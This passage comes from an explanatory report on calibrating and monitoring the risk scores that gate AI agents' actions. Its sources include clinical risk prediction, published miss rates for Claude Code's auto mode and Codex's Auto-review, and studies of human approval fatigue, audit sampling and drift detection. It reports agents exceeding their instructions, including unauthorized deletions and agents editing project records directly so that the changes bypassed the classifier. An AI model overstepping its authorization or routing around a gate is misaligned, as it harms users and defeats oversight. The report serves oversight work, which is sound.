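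Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling's two-parameter curve can't, but it needs many more harmful cases. It also gives a probability of exactly 0 to every action scored below the lowest-scoring harmful case. With six harmful actions among 2,000, that could be most of the traffic, and an action with a probability of 0 passes every threshold, however severe the harm. Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice at launch for most agent gates. Isotonic regression becomes a reasonable option once auditors have found several hundred harmful actions.

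### How NEXUS calibrated its score

*NEXUS*'s logistic regression uses nine features: the number of steps; the numbers of file, database and network steps; the total estimated cost; the variety of tool categories; and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. The developers trained the regression on 240 plans with the equal weighting described above, fitted both calibration maps on 60 others, and then tested the results on 128 plans.

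| Version of the score | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Platt scaling and isotonic regression both removed most of the measured calibration error. *NEXUS* uses Platt scaling, partly because isotonic regression might overfit 60 cases. Platt scaling has the lowest calibration error according to the paper's text, but isotonic regression's is slightly lower in the results table. The difference means little, since relabelling one of the 128 plans could change the error by up to 0.008.

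Two other published results, the calibrated score's catch rate and its Brier score, can't both describe the same scores on the same plans. The score, used alone with a cut-off of 0.70, caught only 37.9% of the 103 unsafe test plans. The other 64 must then have scored below 0.70, and each would have added more than 0.09 to the sum of squared errors. Those plans alone would give a Brier score of at least 0.045, higher than the reported 0.041.

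A larger problem is that fixed templates generated 420 of the 428 plans in the benchmark, and only eight came from real use. A random split therefore tests the score on plans that closely resemble its training cases. About 80% of the test plans were unsafe, whereas only a fraction of a percent of an ordinary agent's actions might be harmful. If an operator installed the scorer where 0.3% of plans were harmful, and the features separated harmful plans from harmless ones just as well, its odds would be nearly 1,400 times too high. A plan scored at 70% would have about a 0.17% chance of being harmful.

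The operator would have to fit a new map on local data, and 60 cases would not be enough. At a harm rate of 0.3%, there is an 84% chance that 60 randomly chosen plans would include no harmful ones.

Much of the safety in NEXUS comes from rules. Two critical violations block a plan whatever its score. If there is only one, the score determines whether NEXUS blocks the plan or asks the user. The share of unsafe plans caught was 94.2% with every pair of thresholds the developers tried, so the benchmark shows that the score helps to choose a response but provides little evidence about the consequences of a badly calibrated score.

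### Verdicts, percentiles and probabilities

Gates produce three kinds of output. A verdict is a decision such as allow or block. A percentile ranks an action's score against other actions' scores, so an action at the 95th percentile is scored as riskier than 95% of the others. A probability estimates how often actions like this one cause the defined event. Only the probability can be compared directly with the cost of review divided by the cost of harm.

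Percentiles are convenient when reviewers' time is fixed. An operator whose staff can check 500 of 10,000 weekly actions can send them the highest-scoring 5%. But if the gate recalculates percentiles on current traffic, it will always send 5%, however dangerous the traffic becomes. Suppose 500 actions score above 1% at launch and another 1,500 score between 0.5% and 1%. The table shows how many actions go to review after each of two changes.

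| Rule for review | At launch | Every risk and every score doubles | Every risk doubles, scores stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above 1% | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| Top 5% of current traffic | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Above the launch period's 95th percentile | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |

In the middle case, the scores correctly reflect the extra risk, but the gate with current percentiles cancels out the increase because its cut-off doubles along with the scores. Basing the percentiles on launch traffic solves this. In the last column, no gate responds because the scores don't reflect the change. Recalibration would then double the probabilities and send 2,000 actions to review under the 1% rule, but it would not affect either percentile rule.

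Verdicts hide the change in another way. A gate's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful actions it allows. Neither gives the risk of an allowed action, which also depends on how common harm is:

P(harm | allowed) = h × FNR / [h × FNR + (1 − h) × (1 − FPR)],

where h is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. With a false negative rate of 17% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the risk of an allowed action is about 0.05% if h is 0.3%, and about 0.5% if h is 3%.

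### Launch accuracy of two deployed gates

Anthropic published those two error rates for auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. It allows read-only tools, and it allows file edits inside the project, which users can check and reverse through version control. It sends shell commands, web requests and most other actions to a classifier, a language model that applies more than twenty default rules covering risks such as irreversible deletion and sending internal data outside.

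The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. It works in two stages. The first gives a single yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same input before deciding. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer route, but three blocks in a row or twenty in a session escalate to the user.

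On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and the full process blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

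Under OpenAI's Auto-review, the coding agent Codex can work freely inside a restricted area called a sandbox. When it asks to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of such requests in a sample from real use. They compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, so the figure measures how rarely it blocks requests that users accept, not how many approved actions were harmful. Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded their instructions.

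Neither company's post reports calibrated probabilities, so an operator would have to fit a probability to either gate's output before calculating an O:E ratio.

### Error rates depend on the cases

The outside test by Ji and colleagues is the strongest evidence that such rates don't carry over to other work. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files in simulated environments. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover and how much was at stake. Permitted and forbidden targets had similar names.

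The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unauthorized. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81% (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%). Part of the reason was that one tier allows project edits without sending them to the classifier. The simulated environments kept their records in project files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the records directly. All 51 unauthorized edits passed this way. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 unauthorized actions that did reach it, or 70%, and it blocked 32% of the authorized ones.

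Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases near the limit of what the user had authorized. Their results vary just as much from task to task. Auto mode missed 53% of unauthorized actions in job cancellation and 93% in file cleanup, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. If the benchmark had included more job cancellations, the same gate would have had a much lower overall miss rate.

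| Test of auto mode | Harmful or unauthorized cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in a study of paid testers (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases from staff sessions (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, classifier only (Ji and colleagues) | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

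The tester study is several months newer than the others, so changes to the classifier may explain some of the variation. The users have also changed, since Anthropic measured the classifier's false positive rate on its own employees, but new terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A company that adopts a gate like this should label a sample of its own actions before relying on any published rate.

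### Language models' own confidence

When a language model reports how sure it is of a verdict, that confidence is a raw score, and evidence from other tasks suggests that it needs calibration as much as any other raw score. The gate that Wu and colleagues built returns a confidence with each verdict, such as 0.98 for one blocked script.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied eight models that predicted hotel cancellations, loan approvals, film preferences and whether readers would consider a comment toxic. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. If passing the case on carries a loss of C and a wrong decision carries a loss of H, the model should act only when its probability of being right is above 1 − C/H. This is the gate's threshold, stated as a probability of success instead of harm. *Act or Escalate?* proves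 that a constant bias in the probability moves the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected loss rises with the size of the bias.

Researchers measured how cautious each model was by telling it how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases and recording how often it handed cases over. The stated accuracy at which a model handed over half its cases ranged from 53% to more than 100%, so some models would hand over most cases even if they were certain to be right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

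They then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it handed over. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments.

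Training helped with only part of the problem. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to compare expected costs step by step, and it then made almost perfect decisions when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, even on a task it had not been trained on. Without that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. When a wrong decision cost four times as much as handing over, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were then right, because it applied correct arithmetic to a wrong probability. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions and newer models may do better, so the result doesn't show how wrong a model's confidence will be on agent actions, but it is a reason to test it.

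A model's risk judgements can also depend on how the operator presents the action. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that older models recognized more than 98% of risks in short abstract descriptions, but only 60% to 88% in full records of the same actions. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%, and the test can't show how often the models raised false alarms. Still, the gap suggests fitting the calibration map to answers given in the format the gate will use.

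### Actions that need a fixed prohibition

For some actions, no realistic amount of data could justify a score. Suppose leaking a customer database would cost $20 million and reviewing an action costs $2. The threshold is then one in 10 million. To show with 95% confidence that a group of actions is safer than that, auditors would have to label about 30 million of them without finding any harm. The operator should prohibit the agent from taking such actions or require a person to carry them out.

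Good candidates for the list of actions that are never approved automatically are those that could cause extreme or irreversible harm and that an agent has little legitimate need to take alone. Examples are sending credentials or customer data outside the company and deleting backups. Turning off logs or changing the gate's settings can also destroy the evidence that auditors need to label later actions, which is a further reason to list them. Anthropic now has a category of actions that its classifier is designed never to approve, including sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

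A prohibition works best when software can enforce it without interpreting the agent's intentions. As the `make clean` example shows, searching commands for the word "delete" is a weak rule. Removing the agent's permission to delete backups is more reliable because it applies whichever command the agent uses. The list of prohibitions should also stay short, since a broad ban on deletion would block a lot of routine work and encourage users to switch the gate off.

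### The baseline report

Before launch, the operator should record the final test results in enough detail for someone to repeat the test. The invented company's report might include the following figures, based on 26,000 audited actions that scored below the 1% threshold.

| Entry | Value at launch | Drift that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions, observed and expected | 75 and 78 | Base rate, mix of actions |
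| O:E ratio, with 95% interval | 0.96 (0.76 to 1.21) | Base rate, mix of actions |
| Calibration slope, with 95% interval | 0.95 (0.7 to 1.2) | Link between features and harm |
| c-statistic | 0.70 | Link between features and harm |
| Share of actions that delete data | 3% | Mix of actions |
| Records with a missing field | 0.4% | Measurement |
| Agreement between two auditors (kappa) | 0.80 | Measurement |

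The intervals matter as much as the O:E ratios themselves. An audit of 2,000 actions with six harmful ones would have given an O:E interval of about 0.4 to 2.2, too wide to tell a well-calibrated score from one that underestimates risk by half. The report should also give O:E ratios for each side-effect class, even if some intervals are wide.

Later checks need to compare the O:E ratio with both 1 and its launch value, because a score can be miscalibrated from the start, as EuroSCORE II was in the Dutch data.

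Alongside the figures, the company should keep the event definition, the observation window, the fitted values of a and b, the thresholds, the list of prohibitions and the versions of the agent's model, system prompt and tools. It should also keep the labelled actions, as far as privacy rules allow. If the definition later changes, auditors can relabel part of the launch sample under the new wording and measure how much of an apparent rise in harm comes from the new wording.

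## Collecting outcomes when the gate hides them

The figures in a baseline report come from labelled actions, and good labels become harder to get once the gate is running. When the gate blocks a deletion, nobody learns whether it would have destroyed anything important. Damage from a deletion the gate allows may be discovered weeks later or never. A working gate also reduces the number of harmful events, so an accurate score can appear to overestimate risk.

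### Outcomes that never happen

*Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* describes the clinical version of the problem. A doctor sees that a patient is at high risk of kidney injury and gives extra fluids, and the injury doesn't happen. The hospital's data now show a good outcome for a high-risk patient, so a model trained on them will underestimate the risk for similar patients. Validation can't reveal the error, because the treatment also affected the outcomes in the test data.

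Labels are selective when past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, the court never finds out whether that person would have committed another crime. In performative prediction, a term that *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) credits to Perdomo and colleagues, a prediction affects the outcome it predicts.

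Suppose that each week 500 of the invented company's actions have an accurate score of 4%, so 20 would do harm if they all ran. Attentive reviewers stop 16 of the 20, so only four harmful events occur and the O:E ratio for these actions is 0.2. If an analyst then refits the score to the observed outcomes, it will fall to 0.8%, below the 1% review threshold. The gate will let all 500 actions through, and the 20 weekly harmful events will return until the next refit raises the score again. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes both the underestimation and the oscillation as known risks of retraining.

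Simulations suggest that the distortion can be large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a clinical model whose true performance never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and its positive predictive value about 65% too low. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes another simulation, which used data from 130,000 critical care admissions. In that simulation, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining on data that its own use had altered.

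A perfect O:E ratio can therefore be a bad sign. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues prove for a simplified setting that a model is useless for doctors' decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after they start using it. If the O:E ratio for an operator's reviewed actions stays at 1 after launch, the reviewers are probably preventing very little.

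A prediction can also lead to the outcome that seems to confirm it. In an example from *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a model gives a patient a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves a life-support machine for patients above 10%. The patient dies without the machine, and when the model is retrained, the death counts as evidence that it was right. An operator would create the same loop by recording every blocked action as harmful.

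### What the operator can still measure

The gate doesn't interfere with actions that score below the threshold, so their outcomes still reflect their true risk. Ansari and colleagues derive the equivalent result for hospitals. If a model affects care only through its alerts, the rate of bad outcomes among patients without an alert is unbiased. An audit of unreviewed actions can therefore test the score's calibration below the threshold.

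Approved actions above the threshold are harder to use. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that monitoring only untreated patients is valid if, among patients with the same prediction, the choice of treatment is unrelated to underlying risk or the bias from that choice stays constant over time. Reviewers of agent actions are likely to break both conditions, because they notice things the scorer misses and their attention varies. If the reviewers who stopped 16 of the 20 harmful actions got tired and stopped only three, the O:E ratio among approved actions would rise from about 0.2 to 0.85, even though the agents hadn't changed.

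The operator can estimate how many harmful events the reviewers prevented. If reviewers stop a share r of harmful actions, dividing the observed number by 1 − r gives the number that would have occurred without review. Four observed events imply 20 if r is 80%, but 40 if r is 90%, so the operator needs a good estimate of r. Ansari and colleagues use a more general correction, which also depends on knowing how well the intervention works.

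Another remedy is to skip the intervention at random. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, consider this the best statistical approach for hospitals but note its ethical difficulties. It is easier to defend for an agent's reversible actions. If an action has a 1.5% risk, skipping a perfect review adds $3 of expected harm and saves $2 in review costs, so skipping 100 such reviews a week would cost the invented company about $100 a week. But only one or two of those 100 actions would turn out harmful, so the evidence would accumulate slowly.

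### Human approvals as labels

Since people already review the flagged actions, an operator might record each approved action as harmless and each refused action as harmful. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes a limited version of this idea, in which experts' decisions replace missing outcomes where the experts are consistent. Reviewers of agent actions are consistent, but their consistency may not reflect careful judgment. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, but some users may approve them by reflex. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving instead of growing trust.

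Some recorded approvals involve no review. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. The log should therefore record whether each approval came from a person or a standing rule.

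Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is still the most direct evidence of how often reviewers miss danger. The testers stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The experiment changed only the text of the prompt, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they would have added little as a second check.

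The sample is large enough that chance alone can't explain the low rate, but the rate may not apply to other settings. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over longer sessions comes from comparing different people, and those who got through many prompts may have been the least careful readers. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to support making auto mode the default.

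Reviewers have done better in other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who set standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of this overreach than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than an automated reviewer. Individual approval was about 6 points better than automated review, a small difference but in the opposite direction to Anthropic's. Approval was still a poor label, since participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under the standing rules.

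Reviewers also approve fewer unsafe actions when they can see an agent's earlier steps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, collected 960 approval decisions from 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the raw invoice rows. Volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% with an interface that linked those steps to the consequence. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, which probably kept the volunteers more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

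Using approvals as labels can produce a plausible O:E ratio even when most of the "harmful" labels are wrong. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 actions, and the score correctly predicts that 40 are harmful. If reviewers approve 97%, they refuse 30, which gives an apparent O:E ratio of 0.75. But if they stop only 13.6% of harmful actions, about five of the 30 refused actions are harmful, and the other 35 harmful actions are labeled "harmless".

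The threshold C/(rH) also depends on the reviewers' catch rate, r. With the costs used earlier, $2 for a review and $200 for a harmful event, it varies widely between these groups.

| Reviewers | Share of harm stopped (r) | Review threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked consequences | 75.8% | 1.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | 2.2% |
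| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic's testers, overall | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 20% |

A higher threshold avoids wasted reviews but doesn't improve safety. If an action carries a 4% risk, reviewers who catch 5% of harm prevent an average of $0.40 of damage for each $2 review. The operator would do better to improve the approval prompts, show fewer of them, or block the action. To measure r, the share of harm its own reviewers catch, an operator can occasionally show them a planted command, as Anthropic did, as long as approving the command never runs it.

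### Other sources of labels

An operator can combine several other sources, each of which misses different kinds of harm.

| Source | Can it label blocked actions? | When the label arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Yes, if auditors judge the likely effect | After the observation window | Labor |
| Replay in a sandbox | Yes | Within minutes | Outside effects, such as payments |
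| Incident reports | No | Days to months later | Harm that nobody notices or reports |
| Reversals | No | Usually within days | Irreversible harm |
| Grading by another model | Yes | Within minutes | Errors shared with the scorer |

Random audits are the only source in the table that can provide a harm rate without relying on people to notice the harm first or software to recognize it. For blocked actions, auditors have to judge what would have happened. This is easier if the event is defined by whether the action was authorized, because whether the user allowed an action doesn't depend on its effects.

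An operator can replay a blocked action in a disposable copy of the workspace, like the one in Wu and colleagues' gate. *Aletheia* (2026) tests the permissions requested by coding-agent rules by running an agent in a sandbox with and without each permission, which takes about 44 seconds and $0.22 per rule. If replays were similar, 1,000 blocked actions would take about 12 hours of computing time and cost $220. The operator must have saved the workspace as it was when the gate blocked the action, because the same command may be harmless a day later.

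Incident reports show what kinds of harm occur but not how often. Price observes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that people don't always report even obvious injuries. A rise in reports may mean only that a company has made reporting easier.

Reversals, such as restoring a deleted file or undoing a code change, are quick to count. But users also reverse harmless actions when they change their minds, and nobody can reverse a leak. If operators relied on reversals alone, they would score the worst actions as safe.

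It is practical to have another model grade every action, but the results can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions shows. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 on the two scales described earlier. Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged all of them, and all came from accounts that had opted in to data use. Serious harm (severity 7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

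Those percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they can't show which mode causes more harm overall. If the pipeline flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work. If the grading model has the same blind spots as the classifier, it will also miss the harm that the classifier let through.

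The comparison is evidence that serious harm occurs in both modes, but its rates can't replace random audits. An operator can still use a model's grades to decide which actions to audit more often, as long as some actions graded harmless also have a known chance of being audited.

### Weighting the audit sample

Auditors find more harm if they concentrate on higher scores, but their sample then contains too many risky actions. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If the sampling procedure had a probability πᵢ of selecting action i, the audited action counts as 1/πᵢ actions:

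estimated harmful events = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose the invented company divides its 20,000 unreviewed weekly actions into two groups by score and audits 1,000 from each.

| Group | Actions | Audited | Harmful actions found | Weight | Estimated harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 15,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Higher scores | 5,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 5 | 45 |
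| All | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10 | | 60 |

The weighted rate is 60 in 20,000, or 0.3%, which matches the predicted rate. The naive rate is 10 in 2,000, or 0.5%, which would give an O:E ratio of 1.67. If the company had previously drawn a simple random sample, an analyst who forgot the weights would see what looks like a sudden rise in harm after the switch to the new sampling plan, and might recalibrate a score that was already right.

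The weights must come from probabilities that the operator set and logged in advance. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle in a simulated hospital, where treatments are assigned at random with known probabilities. The weights then remove the bias without any assumptions about how doctors choose treatments. The paper's unweighted monitor detected some changes fastest but was among the slowest to detect others.

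Uneven sampling can also make the estimate more precise. With these harm rates, an equal split between the groups is close to optimal, and the 2,000 audits give about as much precision as 2,670 from a simple random sample. But when weights are large, a few labels can change the estimate a lot. If the company audited only 150 low-score actions, each would have a weight of 100, and a single harmful one would raise the estimated rate to 0.73%. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of action that has no chance of getting a label, because its weight would be 1/0.

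### Late labels

The company can't calculate its final O:E ratio until the 30-day observation window closes, but it can estimate the ratio earlier if it knows how quickly harm is usually discovered. In the earlier example, people discovered 60% of harmful events within a day and 90% within 30 days, so two-thirds of the events discovered within the window were known after one day. If four events are known after one day, the company can expect a final count of about six.

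This correction fails if the speed of discovery changes. Suppose a new alert system raises the share of events discovered within a day from 60% to 80%, while the 30-day share stays at 90%. About 5.3 of the same six events would then be known after one day, and the old correction would scale that up to eight. Estimated harm would rise by 33% even though only the alerts had changed.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest also monitoring an early substitute for a slow outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. For agents, reversals within 24 hours could serve this purpose. These reversals shouldn't count as final labels in the O:E ratio, but a sudden rise in them would be a reason to audit more actions.

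### Auditors who disagree

Experts can disagree even when given the same evidence. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and agreed unanimously on only 52. Agreement between pairs, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. More concrete questions may help. In Yan's study, three people labelled the capabilities of 120 agent tools, with a kappa of 0.89 on whether a tool handles sensitive data or affects the outside world. However, they worked only from the tools' descriptions, which is easier than deciding whether an action did harm.

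When harm is rare, false alarms by auditors matter more than missed cases. Suppose 0.3% of actions are harmful, and auditors recognize 90% of these but also mislabel 0.3% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.3% × 99.7% ≈ 0.57%,

so a well-calibrated score would appear to underestimate risk by nearly half. In a random sample of 2,000 actions, the auditors would label only about 11 as harmful, so a second auditor can check all of them at little cost. That auditor should also check a random sample of the rest to find missed harm.

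Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, describe a study protocol that agent operators could copy. The study tests a risk score for patients with chest pain and counts heart attacks within 30 days. Two investigators judge the diagnosis independently, a third settles disagreements, and none of them sees the score. If auditors could see an agent action's score, they might look harder for harm when it was high, which would make the score seem better than it was. Auditors do need to see the user's request and the history of the run, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment missed far more unsafe requests without that context.

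### How many audits are enough

The precision of an O:E ratio depends mainly on the number of harmful actions found. With a simple random sample containing n harmful actions, the 95% interval extends roughly 1.96/√n of the ratio's value on either side. A margin of ±20% requires about 96 harmful actions. At a harm rate of 0.3%, the company would have to audit 32,000 actions to find that many, which would take 16 weeks at 2,000 a week. Finding the 200 harmful actions suggested for a calibration curve would take about 33 weeks.

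Finding no harm in a small sample is also weak evidence of safety. If auditors check 1,000 of the 15,000 low-score actions and find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is still about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, so as many as 45 low-score actions a week could be harmful. An operator who wants separate O:E ratios for payments, deletions and outside messages needs enough harmful actions in each class, so it makes sense to audit most heavily where an undetected error would do the most damage.

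## Detecting drift from inputs and from outcomes

The gate's own logs record every action within seconds, so an operator can check them every day for changes in the agents' work. Checking whether a score of 1% still means a 1% chance of harm requires outcomes, and the audit labels that provide them arrive about a month late and include only a few harmful actions a week.

### Signals that need no labels

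The simplest signal is a histogram of the scores. Suppose that at launch 70% of actions fell in the lowest band of scores, 25% in the middle and 5% in the highest, and that the shares are now 60%, 30% and 10%. Banks often condense such a comparison into the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share in band i at launch and qᵢ is the share now. Here it is 0.06, and it would be 0 if nothing had changed.

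An operator can also track the mix of tools the agent uses, the share of actions the gate blocks, and the distance between each new action and the most similar actions in the calibration data, but each signal misses some drift.

| Signal | What can move it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Score histogram | Actions that look riskier or safer to the scorer | A change in harm at the same score |
| Mix of tools | New kinds of work | The same tools used on more sensitive targets |
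| Block rate | More actions above the threshold | Changes below the threshold |
| Distance from calibration data | Unfamiliar actions | Familiar actions in a changed environment |

All four signals miss a change in the link between features and harm. When the odds of harm doubled in the invented deployment, the agents proposed the same actions and the scores did not change, so the signals would have stayed flat while the cost of harm rose by $12,000 a week.

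These signals also react to changes that don't matter. If deletions rise from 3% to 3.5% of 20,000 weekly actions, the weekly count rises from 600 to 700, or about four standard deviations. A significance test would raise an alarm, although the scores may still be well calibrated for the extra deletions. With so much data, the operator should look at the size of a change and not only at its p-value.

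Separate charts for each feature can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose 10% of actions are deletions, 10% happen on shared servers, and 1% are both. If the agents later make all their deletions on shared servers, the dangerous combination becomes ten times as common, but each feature's chart still shows 10%. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a radiology monitor that avoids separate charts by merging image metadata, predicted probabilities and image features into one measure of drift.

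Charts of feature importance don't solve the problem. Feng and colleagues, who recommend control charts for hospital models, warn that most importance measures describe how the existing model uses a feature. A feature's importance can therefore rise just because its values have changed, even if the feature has become less predictive.

The results also depend on what the operator treats as normal. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated 17 agents and compared each one's behavior with a reference distribution. When the reference came from splitting data in half, three healthy agents exceeded the warning threshold by more than 20%. With a different reference, the same three stayed at 70% to 83% of the threshold, and the monitor flagged only the seven agents into which the developers had injected drift. Because the developers designed that drift, the result is weak evidence of how the monitor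 would perform on real agents.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Researchers in Toronto tested label-free monitoring on the records of more than 143,000 patients, whom seven hospitals had admitted to general internal medicine wards over ten years. Their monitor ran a risk model on recent patients and compared its outputs with those for patients from a reference period. The comparison used a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

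MMD² = (mean similarity between pairs of recent cases) + (mean similarity between pairs of reference cases) − 2 × (mean similarity between recent and reference cases).

The three terms cancel if both groups come from the same distribution, and the result is positive if recent cases resemble each other more than they resemble the reference cases.

The monitor detected differences between academic and community hospitals, changes in patients' ages and in admissions from nursing homes, and the effects of the COVID-19 pandemic. It also detected changes in measurement, such as a switch to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage.

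Some of these shifts hurt performance. Models trained in academic hospitals did worse in community hospitals unless the researchers adapted them. When doctors ordered fewer of two common blood tests, accuracy fell for patients with respiratory or neurological disorders. The researchers then used detected shifts to trigger model updates, which worked better than leaving the model unchanged. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the most recent 60 days of data.

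The study is good evidence that label-free signals can be useful, because shifts in these hospitals' data often accompanied a loss of accuracy. But the researchers needed recorded outcomes to find out which shifts were harmful. If a new infection had doubled the death rate among patients whose records looked the same as before, neither the model's outputs nor the discrepancy would have changed. Shifted inputs can also mislead, as with the veterans' risk score, where 19 inputs had shifted but removing them didn't help.

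A label-free alarm on an agent gate is best treated as a reason to label more actions. The documentation for Alibi Detect, a drift-detection library, likewise describes monitoring a model's predictions as a workaround for missing labels.

### Estimating harm without new labels

An operator cannot estimate the O:E ratio from unlabelled actions by using the sum of their scores to estimate how many were harmful. That sum is also the expected number, so the ratio would always be 1.

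Reweighting the launch labels is more informative. In the earlier example of edits and deployments, an operator who knew the true risk of each at launch could apply those risks to the new mix and predict the O:E ratio of 1.19 without labelling any more actions. The prediction is right only if the risk of each kind of action hasn't changed.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) takes a related approach, using estimates of a model's errors in place of the missing labels. The operator uses labelled data to find a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, then tests whether large estimated errors have become more common. However, if the relationship between features and harm changes, the error estimates can become inaccurate along with the scores.

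Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, object that label-free methods rest on assumptions that are difficult to validate. They combine many machine-made labels with a few true ones. In its basic form, their estimate is

harm rate = (rate according to the grader, on unaudited actions) + (rate according to auditors − rate according to the grader, on audited actions).

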